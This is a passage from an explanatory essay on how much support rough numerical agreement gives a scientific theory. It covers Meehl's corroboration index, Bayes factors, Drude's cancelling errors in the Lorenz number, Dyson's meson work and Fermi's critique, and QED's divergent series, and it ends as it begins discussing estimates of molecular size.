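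The psychologists Ronald Serlin and Daniel Lapsley answered Meehl in 1985 with their "good-enough" principle, which says that researchers should decide beforehand how close a result must come to the theory's prediction, then test whether it comes that close instead of testing for any difference at all. A large sample then no longer makes a worthless theory more likely to pass.

For instance, a theory might predict that one group will score at least 4.5 IQ points higher than another. Suppose that influences unrelated to the theory produce differences that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A worthless theory would get the direction right half the time, but the predicted difference of at least 4.5 points would appear only 7% of the time. If it would appear 90% of the time when the theory is true, observing it has a Bayes factor of about 13 in favour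 of the theory.

That calculation requires an estimate of how large the unrelated differences usually are. Meehl called these background relationships the "crud factor", and thought results should have to exceed them, rather than zero, to support a theory. He slightly favoured running large studies to measure them, but admitted that it would be hard to decide which variables to include.

### Predicting a number

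Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, asks readers to imagine he has a theory of the weather. If it predicts rain at some point in April, or more rain in April than in May, nobody will be impressed if it is right. If it correctly names the seven days in April on which rain will fall, out of about two million possible sets of seven days, people will start to take it seriously. They will be even more impressed if it also gets the number of inches roughly right for each day.

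Meehl concludes from this that approximate agreement with a predicted number, ranking or shape of curve is "always more valuable" than evidence of a mere difference, but "always" is too strong. If a true theory has a 90% chance of success, a correct direction has a Bayes factor of 1.8. A match within a factor of ten is stronger evidence only if the prior range is wider than four decades. In the earlier case of a 2.5-decade range, the match had a Bayes factor of 1.1, so a correct direction would have been better evidence.

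Some useful predictions are more specific than a direction but less specific than a number. A theory that ranks five groups has one chance in 120 of getting the whole order right by luck. Meehl's own example is Wien's law, from early work on the radiation inside a hot cavity. The law correctly predicted that measurements taken at different temperatures would all fall on one curve once rescaled, but it did not give the curve's formula.

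Meehl also argues that a successful numerical prediction supports all the parts of a model together. He hypothesized that a single dominant gene predisposes people to schizophrenia. To test this, he needed correct diagnoses of the patients and a psychological test, with known error rates, for carriers of the gene. If the hypothesis is true, about half of the patients' parents carry the gene. The share of parents who test positive should then be halfway between the rate for carriers and the rate for non-carriers, or 35% if those rates were 60% and 10%.

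If 35% of the parents did test positive, Meehl would count this in favour of the gene, the test's error rates and the diagnoses. He says it would be a strange coincidence if the theory were wrong and some unrelated mistake pushed the number back to the predicted value.

A match produced by two cancelling errors is a strange coincidence only if the match is close. Suppose that the theory and an added assumption each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation of half a decade (a factor of about three). The prediction will then fall within 5% of the true value only 2.4% of the time, but within a factor of ten 84% of the time. At the looser tolerance, a miss would be more surprising than a match. The Drude model of metals contains a well-known case of cancelling errors.

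Even agreement within a factor of two would be too loose a test in the gene example. Any result between 17.5% and 70% would pass, and that range covers 85% of the values between 10% and 60%.

### Meehl's corroboration index

In 1990 Meehl proposed an index for scoring predictions against the prior range, or *Spielraum*. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the formulas:

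Corroboration = closeness × intolerance

Closeness = 1 − (deviation / *Spielraum*)

Intolerance = 1 − (tolerance / *Spielraum*)

Here the tolerance is the full width of the interval that the theory allows, so a prediction of a value to within a factor of ten either way has a tolerance of two decades. The deviation is the distance from the measurement to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the measurement falls inside. A theory scores higher on the index when it allows fewer values and when the measurement falls closer to them. Meehl scored a theory's record by averaging the index over its tests.

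| Prediction | Prior range | Result | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten | 12 decades | Hit | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Within a factor of ten | 12 decades | Miss by one decade | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Within a factor of ten | 2.5 decades | Hit | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Direction only | Any, if it allows half the values | Hit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Meehl intended near misses to earn credit, so a narrow prediction that just fails can score much higher on his index than a wide one that succeeds. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of the article in which he proposed the index, compares two predictions about a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts a positive value, and another predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3. If the measurement is 0.4, the first is right and the second is wrong, but the index's formulas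 give the first a score of 0.5 and the second 0.86.

Meehl's reason was that nearly all theories are wrong in some detail, so researchers need to know which ones are worth repairing. Today's theory of the Sun probably contains errors, but it is much nearer the truth than the ancient idea that the Sun is a glowing ball of iron. When a prediction fails, the fault may also lie in an instrument or an added assumption. If a theory has come close to several values that nobody would otherwise have expected, it has what Meehl called "money in the bank", and researchers have good reason to look for the fault elsewhere before giving up the theory.

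But the index scores large errors too highly. When a prediction misses by one decade, the measurement is a factor of 100 from the centre of the prediction. For the earlier model, whose log errors follow a bell curve with 90% of them inside a factor of ten, an error that large favours the state of ignorance by 28 to 1. A prediction in the middle of the 12 decades could be wrong by a factor of a million and still score 0.49, almost as much as a correct directional prediction.

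Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, tested the index with simulated data and found that a prediction's precision affected the score far more than its accuracy did. A high score may be a reason to keep working on a theory, but it is weak evidence that the theory is true.

### How much do the units decide?

Models with different mechanisms sometimes have to give similar values, even when the prior range is very wide. The size of the hydrogen atom is an example.

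Dimensional analysis uses units to work out how one quantity can depend on others. Three constants matter here. The first is the electron's mass, m, in kilograms. The second, k, measures the strength of the electrical attraction between an electron and a proton. It depends on the square of the electron's charge and has units of kg·m³/s². The third is the reduced Planck constant, ħ, which sets the scale of quantum effects. It equals Planck's constant h divided by 2π and has units of kg·m²/s.

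The mass and the attraction cannot make a length by themselves, because only k contains seconds and nothing can cancel them. With ħ it becomes possible. Dividing ħ² by k removes the seconds and leaves kg·m, and dividing by m then leaves metres:

length = C × ħ² / (mk) = C × 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres

C is a number with no units. When C is 1, the length is the Bohr radius, 0.053 nanometres, the standard measure of the size of a hydrogen atom. Any model that uses only these three constants must give the Bohr radius multiplied by some number.

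The units do not determine that number, C, though in simple models it is often close to 1. In quantum mechanics, squeezing an electron into a smaller space gives it more momentum and so more energy of motion. The electrical attraction pulls the electron inward, and the atom settles at the size where the total energy is lowest. If the momentum is ħ divided by the radius, C is exactly 1. Other rough assumptions about the momentum give other values.

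| Assumed momentum at radius r | C | Predicted size | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ħ / r | 1 | 0.053 nm | 0 |
| ħ / 2r | 0.25 | 0.013 nm | −0.60 |
| h / r | 39.5 | 2.1 nm | +1.60 |

The third assumption differs from the first only in using h instead of ħ, yet it gives an atomic size 40 times too large. Dimensional analysis therefore makes a rough match likely but does not guarantee one.

The match is still evidence about which constants matter. If a physicist replaced Planck's constant with the speed of light, the same method would give a length of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about 19,000 times too small. The match therefore supports the claim that Planck's constant controls the size of atoms, but it does not show how the electron is arranged inside the atom.

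### The right size for the wrong atom

In 1910 the Austrian physicist Arthur Haas brought Planck's constant, h, into a model of hydrogen. He started from J. J. Thomson's picture of the atom as a ball of positive charge and placed a single electron in orbit at the ball's surface. Haas assumed that the electron's electrical energy, k/a, where a is the ball's radius, equaled h times the number of orbits per second.

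The ordinary laws of motion give the number of orbits per second as √(k/ma³) / 2π. Putting this into Haas's assumption gives an equation for the radius:

k/a = ħ × √(k/ma³), so a = ħ² / (mk)

Haas obtained exactly the Bohr radius three years before Niels Bohr published his own model. He already knew roughly how large atoms were and was mainly trying to explain Planck's constant, so this was not an advance prediction.

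Haas's model of the atom was wrong. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford concluded that the positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus, because some of the alpha particles that his colleagues fired at thin metal foil had bounced back. The nucleus of hydrogen is about 60,000 times smaller than Haas's ball of charge. But Haas's rule gives the same orbital radius for either atom, because an evenly charged ball pulls on an electron at its surface exactly as hard as it would if all the charge were at the centre. The Bayes factor between the two models is therefore 1.

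Light from hydrogen provided a better test. Haas took the electron's orbital frequency to be the upper limit of the Balmer series, a set of visible and near-ultraviolet frequencies that hydrogen emits. With modern values of the constants, his electron circles 6.6 × 10¹⁵ times a second, while the series ends at 8.2 × 10¹⁴. The prediction is eight times too high, a log error of 0.9, so anyone using a tolerance of a factor of ten would have counted it as another success.

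Bohr's model of 1913 had a nucleus and a different rule for which orbits an electron can occupy. It matched the constant that sets hydrogen's frequencies to within about 6%, with no adjustable number. This was much stronger evidence than matching the size of the atom, and it favoured Bohr's rule over Haas's. But part of Bohr's mechanism was also wrong. In his model, an electron in the lowest energy state circles the nucleus, whereas in the quantum mechanics that replaced it in the 1920s, that electron follows no orbit and has no angular momentum, even though the newer theory gives the same energy levels.

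### Dirac's large numbers

In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac drew a much bolder conclusion from a rough match. The electrical attraction between an electron and a proton is about 2.3 × 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational attraction between them. Dirac compared this ratio with the age of the universe, measured in a unit of about 9.4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds built from the electron's charge and mass and the speed of light. Astronomers then thought the universe was about 2 billion years old, or 7 × 10³⁹ of these units, which is only three times the ratio of the forces.

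Dirac did not believe that two such enormous numbers could agree by accident, so he proposed a law of nature that keeps them in proportion. The ratio of the forces would then have to grow as the universe ages, and he suggested that gravity weakens over time.

The agreement is less impressive now that astronomers put the age of the universe at 13.8 billion years, about 20 times the ratio of the forces in Dirac's units. It also depends on the unit chosen. If the unit comes from Planck's constant, the speed of light and the proton's mass, the age is about 270 times the ratio. Still, even agreement within a factor of 270 would be unlikely if the age could have been anywhere in a range of 40 orders of magnitude.

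In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke explained the agreement without changing the law of gravity. Physicists are made of elements such as carbon, which form in stars, so they could not exist until some stars had lived and died. They also need a star that is still burning to keep them warm. They should therefore expect the age of the universe to be comparable to the lifetimes of stars.

Those lifetimes depend on the same ratio of forces. A star's supply of fuel is proportional to its mass. Its maximum brightness, above which its light would blow away its outer layers, is proportional to its mass multiplied by the strength of gravity. Dividing the fuel by the rate of burning at that brightness cancels the mass and gives the shortest time a star can last. In Dirac's units, this is about 0.005 times his ratio of forces, or 3 million years. Stars like the Sun burn far more slowly and last about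 10 billion years, 15 times the ratio.

On Dicke's account, an observer would expect the age and the ratio to agree within two or three orders of magnitude. Dirac's law also leads to rough agreement, so the match is poor evidence for either explanation over the other. Dirac replied that no argument decisively favored either one, and that he preferred his own because it allowed life to continue forever.

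Later measurements of gravity provided evidence about Dirac's original law that the rough match could not. If the strength of gravity is inversely proportional to the age of the universe, it should now be falling by about 7 parts in 100 billion each year. By bouncing lasers off reflectors on the Moon, researchers have shown that any change is less than about one part in a trillion a year, at least 70 times smaller than the law predicts. This counts heavily against the law.

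### Which part of the model gets the credit?

You can test whether a match supports a particular part of a model by replacing that part with a serious alternative and repeating the calculation. In Haas's model, replacing the ball of charge with a nucleus leaves the radius unchanged, so the radius is no evidence for the ball. Replacing Planck's constant with the speed of light destroys the match, so the radius supports a role for Planck's constant. The coincidence that impressed Dirac still holds if gravity stays constant, so it gives little support to the claim that gravity is weakening.

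A correct direction supports the claim that one thing is higher than another, and in a randomised experiment it can also show that the treatment caused the difference. It is rarely good evidence for why the treatment works, because many explanations predict the same direction. A match in scale can show which quantities matter and rule out models whose values are many orders of magnitude off. It supports a mechanism only against rival models that would probably have got the scale wrong. Even Haas's incorrect account of hydrogen's light would have passed a test with a tolerance of a factor of ten.

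## How do uncontrolled approximations weaken the evidence?

Physicists can solve very few models exactly. They usually have to simplify the equations to get a number, and the simplification adds its own error. The earlier calculations gave a true model a 90% chance of matching the measurement, but that figure makes sense only if physicists know roughly how large this error is.

With a controlled approximation, somebody does. For example, an object falls from rest through air, and drag slows it in proportion to its speed. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is the strength of the drag, the speed after t seconds is:

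v = (g/k) × (1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When kt is small, each term is much smaller than the one before, so the first term, gt, is nearly right on its own. The error is never larger than the second term, which is kt/2 times the first. If k is 0.01 per second, then after two seconds gt is wrong by at most about 1%. After 1,000 seconds it is ten times too high, but we can discover the problem without measuring the speed, because the bound has grown to five times gt.

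An uncontrolled approximation comes with no bound on the error it introduces and no estimate of it. *Theories Without Models* (Antoniou and Thébault 2024) distinguishes simplifications whose effect nobody can estimate yet from "uncontrollable" ones, whose effect we have good reason to think nobody will ever be able to estimate.

Limiting the error in each step of a calculation may not limit the error in the whole. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, studied a model of how cells respond to growth factors. It had 48 adjustable numbers, fitted 63 data points reasonably well and correctly predicted new experiments. It used a common shortcut, treating each enzyme reaction as one step instead of two. White and colleagues built a version with both steps and 70 adjustable numbers, and chose settings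 for which the shortcut should cause an error of no more than 10% in any single reaction. They then used this version to simulate five further experiments, and the 48-number model could not fit the results. The usual condition for the shortcut applies to a reaction in isolation, but these reactions formed a network. Because the data were simulated, this shows that small errors can combine badly, but not how often they do so in real cells.

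### Describing a system or replacing it

In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher John Norton uses a falling object to distinguish approximations from idealizations, which scientists often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study, such as "the object's speed is about gt". An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, with some properties that roughly describe the one under study. An object falling in a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, is an idealization of the object falling in air.

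Going from the approximation to the idealization is easy here. The philosopher Michael Redhead thought it was always possible, but Norton gives cases where it is not. The surface area of a sphere divided by its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so zero is a good approximation to this ratio for a huge sphere. But no sphere has a ratio of exactly zero, because it would have to be infinitely large, and every point on a sphere is a finite distance from the centre.

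Sometimes the idealized system exists but has the wrong properties. If you stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction, its ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but its shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. An ellipsoid ten times as long as it is wide has a ratio of 2.37, so 3π/4 is 0.5% too low, while the cylinder's ratio is 16% too low. Somebody who measured the ellipsoid and found that 3π/4 was accurate would have no reason to accept the cylinder as a model of it.

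An idealization can also work for one property and fail for another. In Norton's example, a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block if you want to know how it stacks, but not how it floats. A match therefore supports the description that produced it, and any further claim about the system needs its own evidence.

### Putting the unknown error into the Bayes factor

We can include an approximation's error in the Bayes factor by assuming that, when the model is true, the log error follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of s decades. The chance p of a match within a factor of ten is then the share of the curve between −1 and 1. The rival, with a 12-decade prior range, still has a one in six chance of matching.

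| s (decades) | Typical error | True model matches | Bayes factor for a match | Bayes factor for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Factor of 3 | 95% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Factor of 10 | 68% | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Factor of 100 | 38% | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Factor of 1,000 | 26% | 1.6 | 0.89 |

If the approximation error has a spread of half a decade, a match raises the probability that the model is true from 50% to 85%, and a miss lowers it to 5%. With a spread of three decades, a match raises it only to 61% and a miss lowers it only to 47%. When the error is that large, even a true model's predictions are scattered over much of the prior range, so they match the measurement only slightly more often than a guess would. Most of them miss, so a miss is weak evidence against the model.

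As the approximation error grows, failures lose their weight as evidence even faster than successes do. When the error is half an order of magnitude, one miss counts 18 to 1 against the model. When it is three orders of magnitude, ten misses in a row count only about 3 to 1 against it, and that assumes their errors are independent, which is unlikely if they all come from the same approximation. In *Agreement Between Theory and Experiment*, Aharoni (1995) warned physicists that a wrong theory sometimes agrees with experiment and that a correct theory sometimes disagrees with a correct experiment.

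Anyone who thinks that a model's simplifications could easily cause an error of a factor of 1,000 should treat a match as weak evidence for the model, with a Bayes factor of about 1.6. That uncertainty applies whether the prediction matches or misses, but modellers can be tempted to credit the model for a match and blame the simplifications for a miss.

With an uncontrolled approximation, nobody knows s, the spread of the error, so p, the chance of a match if the model is right, has to be averaged over the plausible values of s. If spreads of 0.5 and 3 decades seem equally likely, the average is 61%, and the Bayes factor is 3.6 for a match and 0.47 for a miss. After a miss, somebody who still believes the model has to conclude that the approximation was probably bad, because the chance that its spread is only half a decade has fallen from 50% to 6%. This conclusion can be right, as it was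 for the perfume estimate that left out air currents.

These figures assume that the approximation is as likely to be too high as too low. If the approximation has a spread of half a decade but tends to be ten times too high, a true model matches only half the time, and the Bayes factor for a match drops from 5.7 to 3.0.

### Choosing the approximation that works

When nobody can estimate the errors in advance, there are often several reasonable ways to simplify a model and no obvious way to choose between them. A modeller might try five and publish the one that comes closest to the measurement. If the five predictions are unrelated, each has one chance in six of matching under the rival, and the chance that at least one matches is:

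1 − (5/6)⁵ = 0.60

A false model produces at least one match in five tries 60% of the time, so even if a true model were certain to produce one, the Bayes factor would be 1/0.60, or 1.7. With ten tries it would be at most 1.2. If each approximation has a spread of three decades, a true model produces at least one match in five tries 78% of the time, and the Bayes factor is 1.3. A reader who sees only the successful approximation, and assumes it has a spread of half a decade, would calculate a Bayes factor of 5.7.

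Choosing approximations by how well they match the measurement is easy to miss, because the theory itself never changes. The modeller can truthfully say that the theory has no adjustable numbers, even though choosing what to leave out has adjusted the prediction in the same way. Some choices are harmless, such as dropping an approximation because it breaks the conservation of energy, which would have been an equally good reason before the measurement.

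Publishing all five predictions would help readers estimate the error. If each approximation had an independent error with a spread of half a decade, two predictions would typically differ by about 0.7 decades. Predictions scattered over six decades would show that at least some of the errors are much larger.

### Drude's model of metals

Metals that conduct electricity well usually conduct heat well too. If you divide a metal's thermal conductivity by its electrical conductivity and by its temperature, you get the Lorenz number, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ volts squared per kelvin squared for most metals at room temperature. In 1900 the German physicist Paul Drude calculated it by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of small particles that collide with fixed atoms. His value was 2.23 × 10⁻⁸, only 7% too low.

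Singh (2024), in *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction*, goes through the calculation. Let n be the number of electrons per unit volume, e their charge, m their mass and τ the average time between collisions. Let c be the electrons' heat capacity per unit volume, which is the energy needed to warm them by one degree, and v² the average square of their speed. Then:

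electrical conductivity = ne²τ/m

thermal conductivity = cv²τ/3

Lorenz number = mcv² / (3ne²T)

The collision time conveniently cancels out, since Drude had no independent way to calculate it. For a gas of ordinary particles at temperature T, c is 3nk/2 and v² is 3kT/m, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The Lorenz number is then (3/2)(k/e)², or 1.11 × 10⁻⁸, which is half the value Drude reported.

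The extra factor of two was a mistake. Drude assumed that an electron picked at a random moment is, on average, halfway between two collisions, so the electric field has been accelerating it for half of τ. But if collisions happen at random, the average time since the last one is the whole of τ, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Drude's electrical conductivity was therefore half what it should have been. He took his formula for thermal conductivity from the theory of gases, and it did not contain this mistake, so the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity was too large by a factor of two. Hendrik Lorentz removed the error in 1905 by using a single collision time for both conductivities. The corrected prediction was 54% too low instead of 7%.

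The model also contained two much larger errors, which physicists could explain only after they developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s. No two electrons can occupy the same state. Most electrons in a metal therefore can't absorb a little heat, since the states just above them are already full. Only the small share with the highest energies can, and these electrons move very fast. Singh puts both errors at roughly a factor of a hundred. Using modern theory for copper at room temperature, they are:

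| Part of Drude's calculation | Effect on the Lorenz number | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity of the electrons | 83 times too high | +1.92 |
| Average square of their speed | 181 times too low | −2.26 |
| Mistake about collision times | 2 times too high | +0.30 |
| Total | 9% too low | −0.04 |

(The total is 9% here because the comparison is with the modern theoretical value, 2.44 × 10⁻⁸.)

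Meehl would have called such a close match a strange coincidence if the theory were wrong. If the two large errors had been independent, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, their product would have come within 7% of the right answer less than 1% of the time. But the errors were closely related, because both depend on the Fermi temperature, a measure of the energy of the fastest electrons, which is about 82,000 kelvin for copper. The higher it is, the fewer electrons can absorb heat, and the faster those electrons move. The correct heat capacity is proportional to T divided by the Fermi temperature, and the correct v² is proportional to the Fermi temperature, so the Fermi temperature cancels when they are multiplied, leaving (π²/3)(k/e)². The coefficient π²/3 is about 3.29, close to Drude's value of 3.

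Other measurements can separate the errors. If each copper atom supplies one free electron, Drude's gas should raise the metal's heat capacity by half. At room temperature, copper has about the heat capacity expected from its vibrating atoms alone, so the electrons contribute almost nothing. The predicted total is only about 50% too high, which someone with a loose tolerance might have accepted. The error is obvious at 1 kelvin, where the atoms hardly contribute and Drude's model gives the electrons a heat capacity about 18,000 times the measured value.

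A second measurement uses the voltage that appears when one end of a metal bar is hotter than the other. In Drude's model this voltage depends on the electrons' heat capacity but not on their speed, so an error in the speed can't offset the error in the heat capacity. The model predicts 43 microvolts per kelvin, but many metals produce only a few, and in copper the voltage has the opposite sign. Physicists can also find the electrons' speed by shining light on a metal and measuring the electrons that the light knocks out. The fastest electrons in copper move at more than a million metres per second, compared with about 117,000 for Drude's gas.

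*Electronic Contributions to Thermal Properties*, a set of lecture notes, concludes that the classical calculation gets the order of magnitude "only accidentally", and that the fault lies in how it treats the electrons' energies rather than in the idea of mobile electrons. The numerical agreement does seem accidental, but the cancellation of τ was not. It explains why such different metals have nearly the same Lorenz number, and it also holds in the quantum theory. Drude's success was therefore reasonable evidence that the same electrons carry both charge and heat, but poor evidence that they behave like a gas of ordinary particles.

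### Dyson's visit to Fermi

In 1951 Freeman Dyson, a young professor at Cornell, started a project to calculate how pions (short-lived mesons lighter than the proton) bounce off protons. He and his colleagues had recently had great success with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, and they hoped that similar methods would work for the strong force that holds nuclei together. They used pseudoscalar meson theory, in which protons and neutrons interact by exchanging pions.

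The difficulty was the strength of the force. Quantum electrodynamics gives its predictions as a series in α/π, which is about 0.0023, so each term should be far smaller than the last. In meson theory the number corresponding to α is about 14, according to *Historical perspective and future prospects for nuclear interactions* (2017), and dividing it by π gives 4.5. Unless the coefficients shrink quickly, each term is then larger than the one before, and keeping only the first few is unjustified. According to *On the history of the strong interaction* (2012), countless doctoral students used such series anyway.

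Dyson's team tried to avoid the problem with the Tamm–Dancoff method, which keeps only the simplest combinations of particles that can appear during a collision. In *Work on the strong interactions*, a 1998 Web of Stories interview, Dyson called these "very crude approximations". The team also had to cut off parts of the calculation that would otherwise have been infinite. After about a year and a half, the results agreed fairly well with measurements that Enrico Fermi was making in Chicago.

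Dyson (2004) recalled in *Nature* that when he took the graphs to Fermi in the spring of 1953, Fermi barely looked at them. Fermi said that a theoretical physicist needs either a clear physical picture of the process or a precise and consistent mathematical method, and that Dyson had neither. The cut-offs had no solid basis in physics or mathematics. When Dyson asked about the agreement with the measurements, Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters he had used. Dyson said four, and Fermi replied that John von Neumann used to say, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant".

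Fermi's objections correspond to two separate weaknesses in the evidence. Without a physical picture or a reliable method, nobody could estimate the error in the calculation, which could easily have made a true theory miss the measurements and might have made a false one match them. The four parameters would also have helped even a worthless theory to match, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked on the graphs.

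In Dyson's defence, a model with four adjustable parameters can easily fail to fit a curve with 40 well-measured points and many bumps. The value of his fit depends on how many independent features the data had and how much the cut-offs could change the predictions. Dyson's accounts do not go into this, but he knew the calculation better than anyone and gave up the argument immediately.

The team published the work and moved on to other subjects, but the theory did not survive. *Historical perspective and future prospects for nuclear interactions* explains that the theory predicted huge effects from short-lived pairs of particles, but experiments did not show them. Physicists later found that protons and pions are made of quarks, and the modern theory of the strong force describes quarks and the particles that bind them. In Web of Stories' *Fermi's rejection of our work*, Dyson says that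 any agreement with experiment had been "illusory". Physicists still use the exchange of pions to describe the nuclear force at longer distances, though they do not treat pions as fundamental.

Fermi had good reasons to dismiss the match, even without the later discovery of quarks. That discovery does not by itself prove he was right to do so, because good evidence sometimes favours a false theory. A failed prediction would not have settled much either, because Dyson could have blamed the cut-offs or the missing particles. *From Bjorken Scaling to Scaling Violations* (2025) similarly says that throughout this period, physicists would have thought the correct theory of the strong force useless even if they had been told it, because they had no reliable way to calculate anything with it.

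### Quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) makes some of the most accurate predictions in science, but nobody has proved how large the errors in its calculations are. This makes it a hard case for anyone who distrusts uncontrolled approximations.

The best-known prediction concerns the electron's magnetism. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and it is stronger than an earlier theory predicted by a fraction of 0.00115965218. QED gives this fraction as a series, where α is about 1/137:

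0.5(α/π) − 0.328(α/π)² + 1.181(α/π)³ − …

| Terms included | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00116140973 | 0.15% too high |
| 2 | 0.00115963743 | 0.0013% too low |
| 3 | 0.00115965223 | 0.000004% too high |

Julian Schwinger calculated the first term in 1948. Physicists have now calculated five, and the fifth involved 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each representing a contribution to be calculated. With all five terms and some small effects of other particles, the prediction agrees with the measurement to about one part in a billion. The main limit is the value of α, because its best measurements, from experiments with caesium and rubidium atoms, disagree by about that much.

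However, the series almost certainly does not add up to a finite total. Dyson argued in 1952, a year before he met Fermi, that its later terms must eventually grow without limit. A series like that can still be useful. A simple example is:

1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …

When x is 0.1, the first four terms give 0.914. The terms shrink until about the tenth, then start to grow, and the one containing x³⁰ is 265. The series comes from a known function, the integral of e^(−t)/(1 + xt) over all positive t, which equals 0.9156 when x is 0.1. Mathematicians can prove that the error is always smaller than the first term left out, so the approximation is controlled even though the series diverges.

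QED lacks that proof because nobody has the exact function. The series doesn't determine it, since different functions can have the same series. Adding e^(−1/x) to the function in the example would not change any of the terms, but it would add 0.000045 to the answer when x is 0.1, and about 10⁻⁶⁰ when x is 1/137. A contribution of this kind may well be negligible in QED, but no one has shown that it is. Borel summation can sometimes pick out a single function from a divergent series, but physicists don't expect it to work for QED.

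Even so, the match is so close that it is strong evidence without a proof that the approximation is good. A small prior chance that it is good is enough. Suppose a physicist thinks that, even if QED is true, there is only a 1% chance that its prediction is accurate to one part in a billion. Suppose also that the rival spreads its probability evenly over a single decade. The rival then has less than one chance in a billion of coming that close, so the Bayes factor is still more than 10 million.

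A rough match cannot make up for not knowing how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the approximation has a 1% chance of a half-decade spread and a 99% chance of a three-decade spread. A match within a factor of ten over a range of 12 decades then has a Bayes factor of only 1.6, the same as if the half-decade spread had been ruled out.

A close match can still come from related errors, as it did in Drude's model. This is less likely in QED, because its prediction for the electron depends almost entirely on α, which comes from other experiments, and each added term has brought the result closer to the measurement. QED's infinities are also less of a problem than those in Dyson's meson calculation. Physicists cut off the infinite parts at some high energy, then rewrite the result in terms of the electron's measured charge and mass, and the cut-off disappears from the answer. In the meson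 calculation, the cut-off procedures left four adjustable numbers.

That procedure, renormalization, looks suspicious to many philosophers. Fraser (2017), in *The Real Problem with Perturbative Quantum Field Theory*, uses Norton's distinction to defend it. Critics complain that the calculations are not rigorous and that a theorem proved by Rudolf Haag and others shows the assumptions behind them to be inconsistent. Fraser replies that both complaints treat the calculations as an attempt to describe a complete physical system. In his view, they only give inexact values for particular quantities, just as zero is an inexact value for the area-to-volume ratio of a huge sphere. We can use QED's numbers without believing in the inconsistent system, just as we can use that zero without believing in an infinite sphere.

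Fraser sees the real problem as explaining why those numbers are so good. Part of the answer comes from the renormalization group, a set of methods for studying how a theory behaves at different energies. These methods indicate that low-energy behavior depends very little on the unknown physics at very high energies. The cut-off then has a physical justification, because it discards details that hardly affect the result. Fraser thinks much of this explanation still has to be worked out.

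Antoniou and Thébault say that a model belongs to a theory only if it follows from the theory, either exactly or through controlled approximations. QED's predictions depend on two uncontrolled steps, stopping the series after a few terms and removing the cut-off, so Antoniou and Thébault conclude that QED has no models. On a standard philosophical definition, a theory fits the observations only if one of its models does, so QED would not fit them at all. Antoniou and Thébault call this absurd, so one of the definitions has to change.

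They object to accepting uncontrolled approximations as well, because a modeller could then add arbitrary steps to any theory until it matched the data and claim the match as a success for the theory. They are more sympathetic to accepting only approximations with a good theoretical motivation, but they see no clear rule for deciding which ones qualify. A different theory might also supply the missing control. For instance, a future theory of gravity might settle how QED behaves at extremely high energies.

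Their argument matters more for what counts as a model than for how much evidence the match provides. Their definition depends on whether an approximation is controlled, while the Bayes factor depends only on the probability of different errors. For QED, there is good reason to think the relevant errors are tiny. If electrons were the only charged particles, a simple calculation suggests that the electric force would become infinitely strong at an energy about 10²⁸⁰ times that of an electron at rest, which is vastly more than the energy of all the matter in the observable universe. This infinity is a serious problem for the claim that QED is correct at every energy, but it hardly affects a prediction about the magnetism of a single electron.

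## Is the case stronger when several rough methods agree?

A match between a calculation and one measurement is weak evidence when nobody knows how large the calculation's error is. Several calculations can provide stronger evidence. If four methods with nothing in common give nearly the same value, luck is a poor explanation, even if no single method deserves much trust.

Suppose that n methods are worthless and scatter their answers independently and evenly over a prior range of D decades. The chance that all the answers fall within r decades of one another is:

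n(r/D)^(n−1) − (n−1)(r/D)^n

The first term arises because any of the n methods could give the lowest answer, and each of the others then has a chance of r/D of landing less than r decades above it. The second term corrects for cases in which the lowest answer is less than r decades from the top of the range, which leaves less room above it.

In the table, the prior range spans ten orders of magnitude, and answers count as agreeing if they all lie within a factor of ten of one another. The Bayes factors are calculated on the assumption that working methods would agree this closely 90% of the time.

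| Methods | Chance that worthless methods agree | Bayes factor for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 32 |
| 4 | 0.37% | 243 |
| 6 | 0.0055% | 16,000 |

The prior range matters here too. If people already knew the quantity to within a range of two orders of magnitude, four worthless methods would agree 31% of the time, and the Bayes factor would be only 2.9.

These figures also depend on the methods erring independently. Suppose the methods, if wrong, have a 10% chance of sharing a mistake that shifts all their answers by the same factor. Methods that share such a mistake agree as often as working methods do, so the Bayes factor for four methods drops from 243 to 9.6. Adding more methods hardly helps, because the Bayes factor can never exceed 10.

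Leaving out the methods that disagree has a similar effect. If someone tries seven worthless methods and reports the four that agree best, the chance of finding four within a factor of ten rises from 0.37% to about 9%, so the Bayes factor is at most 11.

### The size of atoms

In 1865 the Austrian schoolteacher Josef Loschmidt used the theory of gases to make the first estimate of the number of molecules in a cubic centimetre of gas, according to Scientific American. Five years later the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, combined the same theory with three other ways of estimating the size of molecules.

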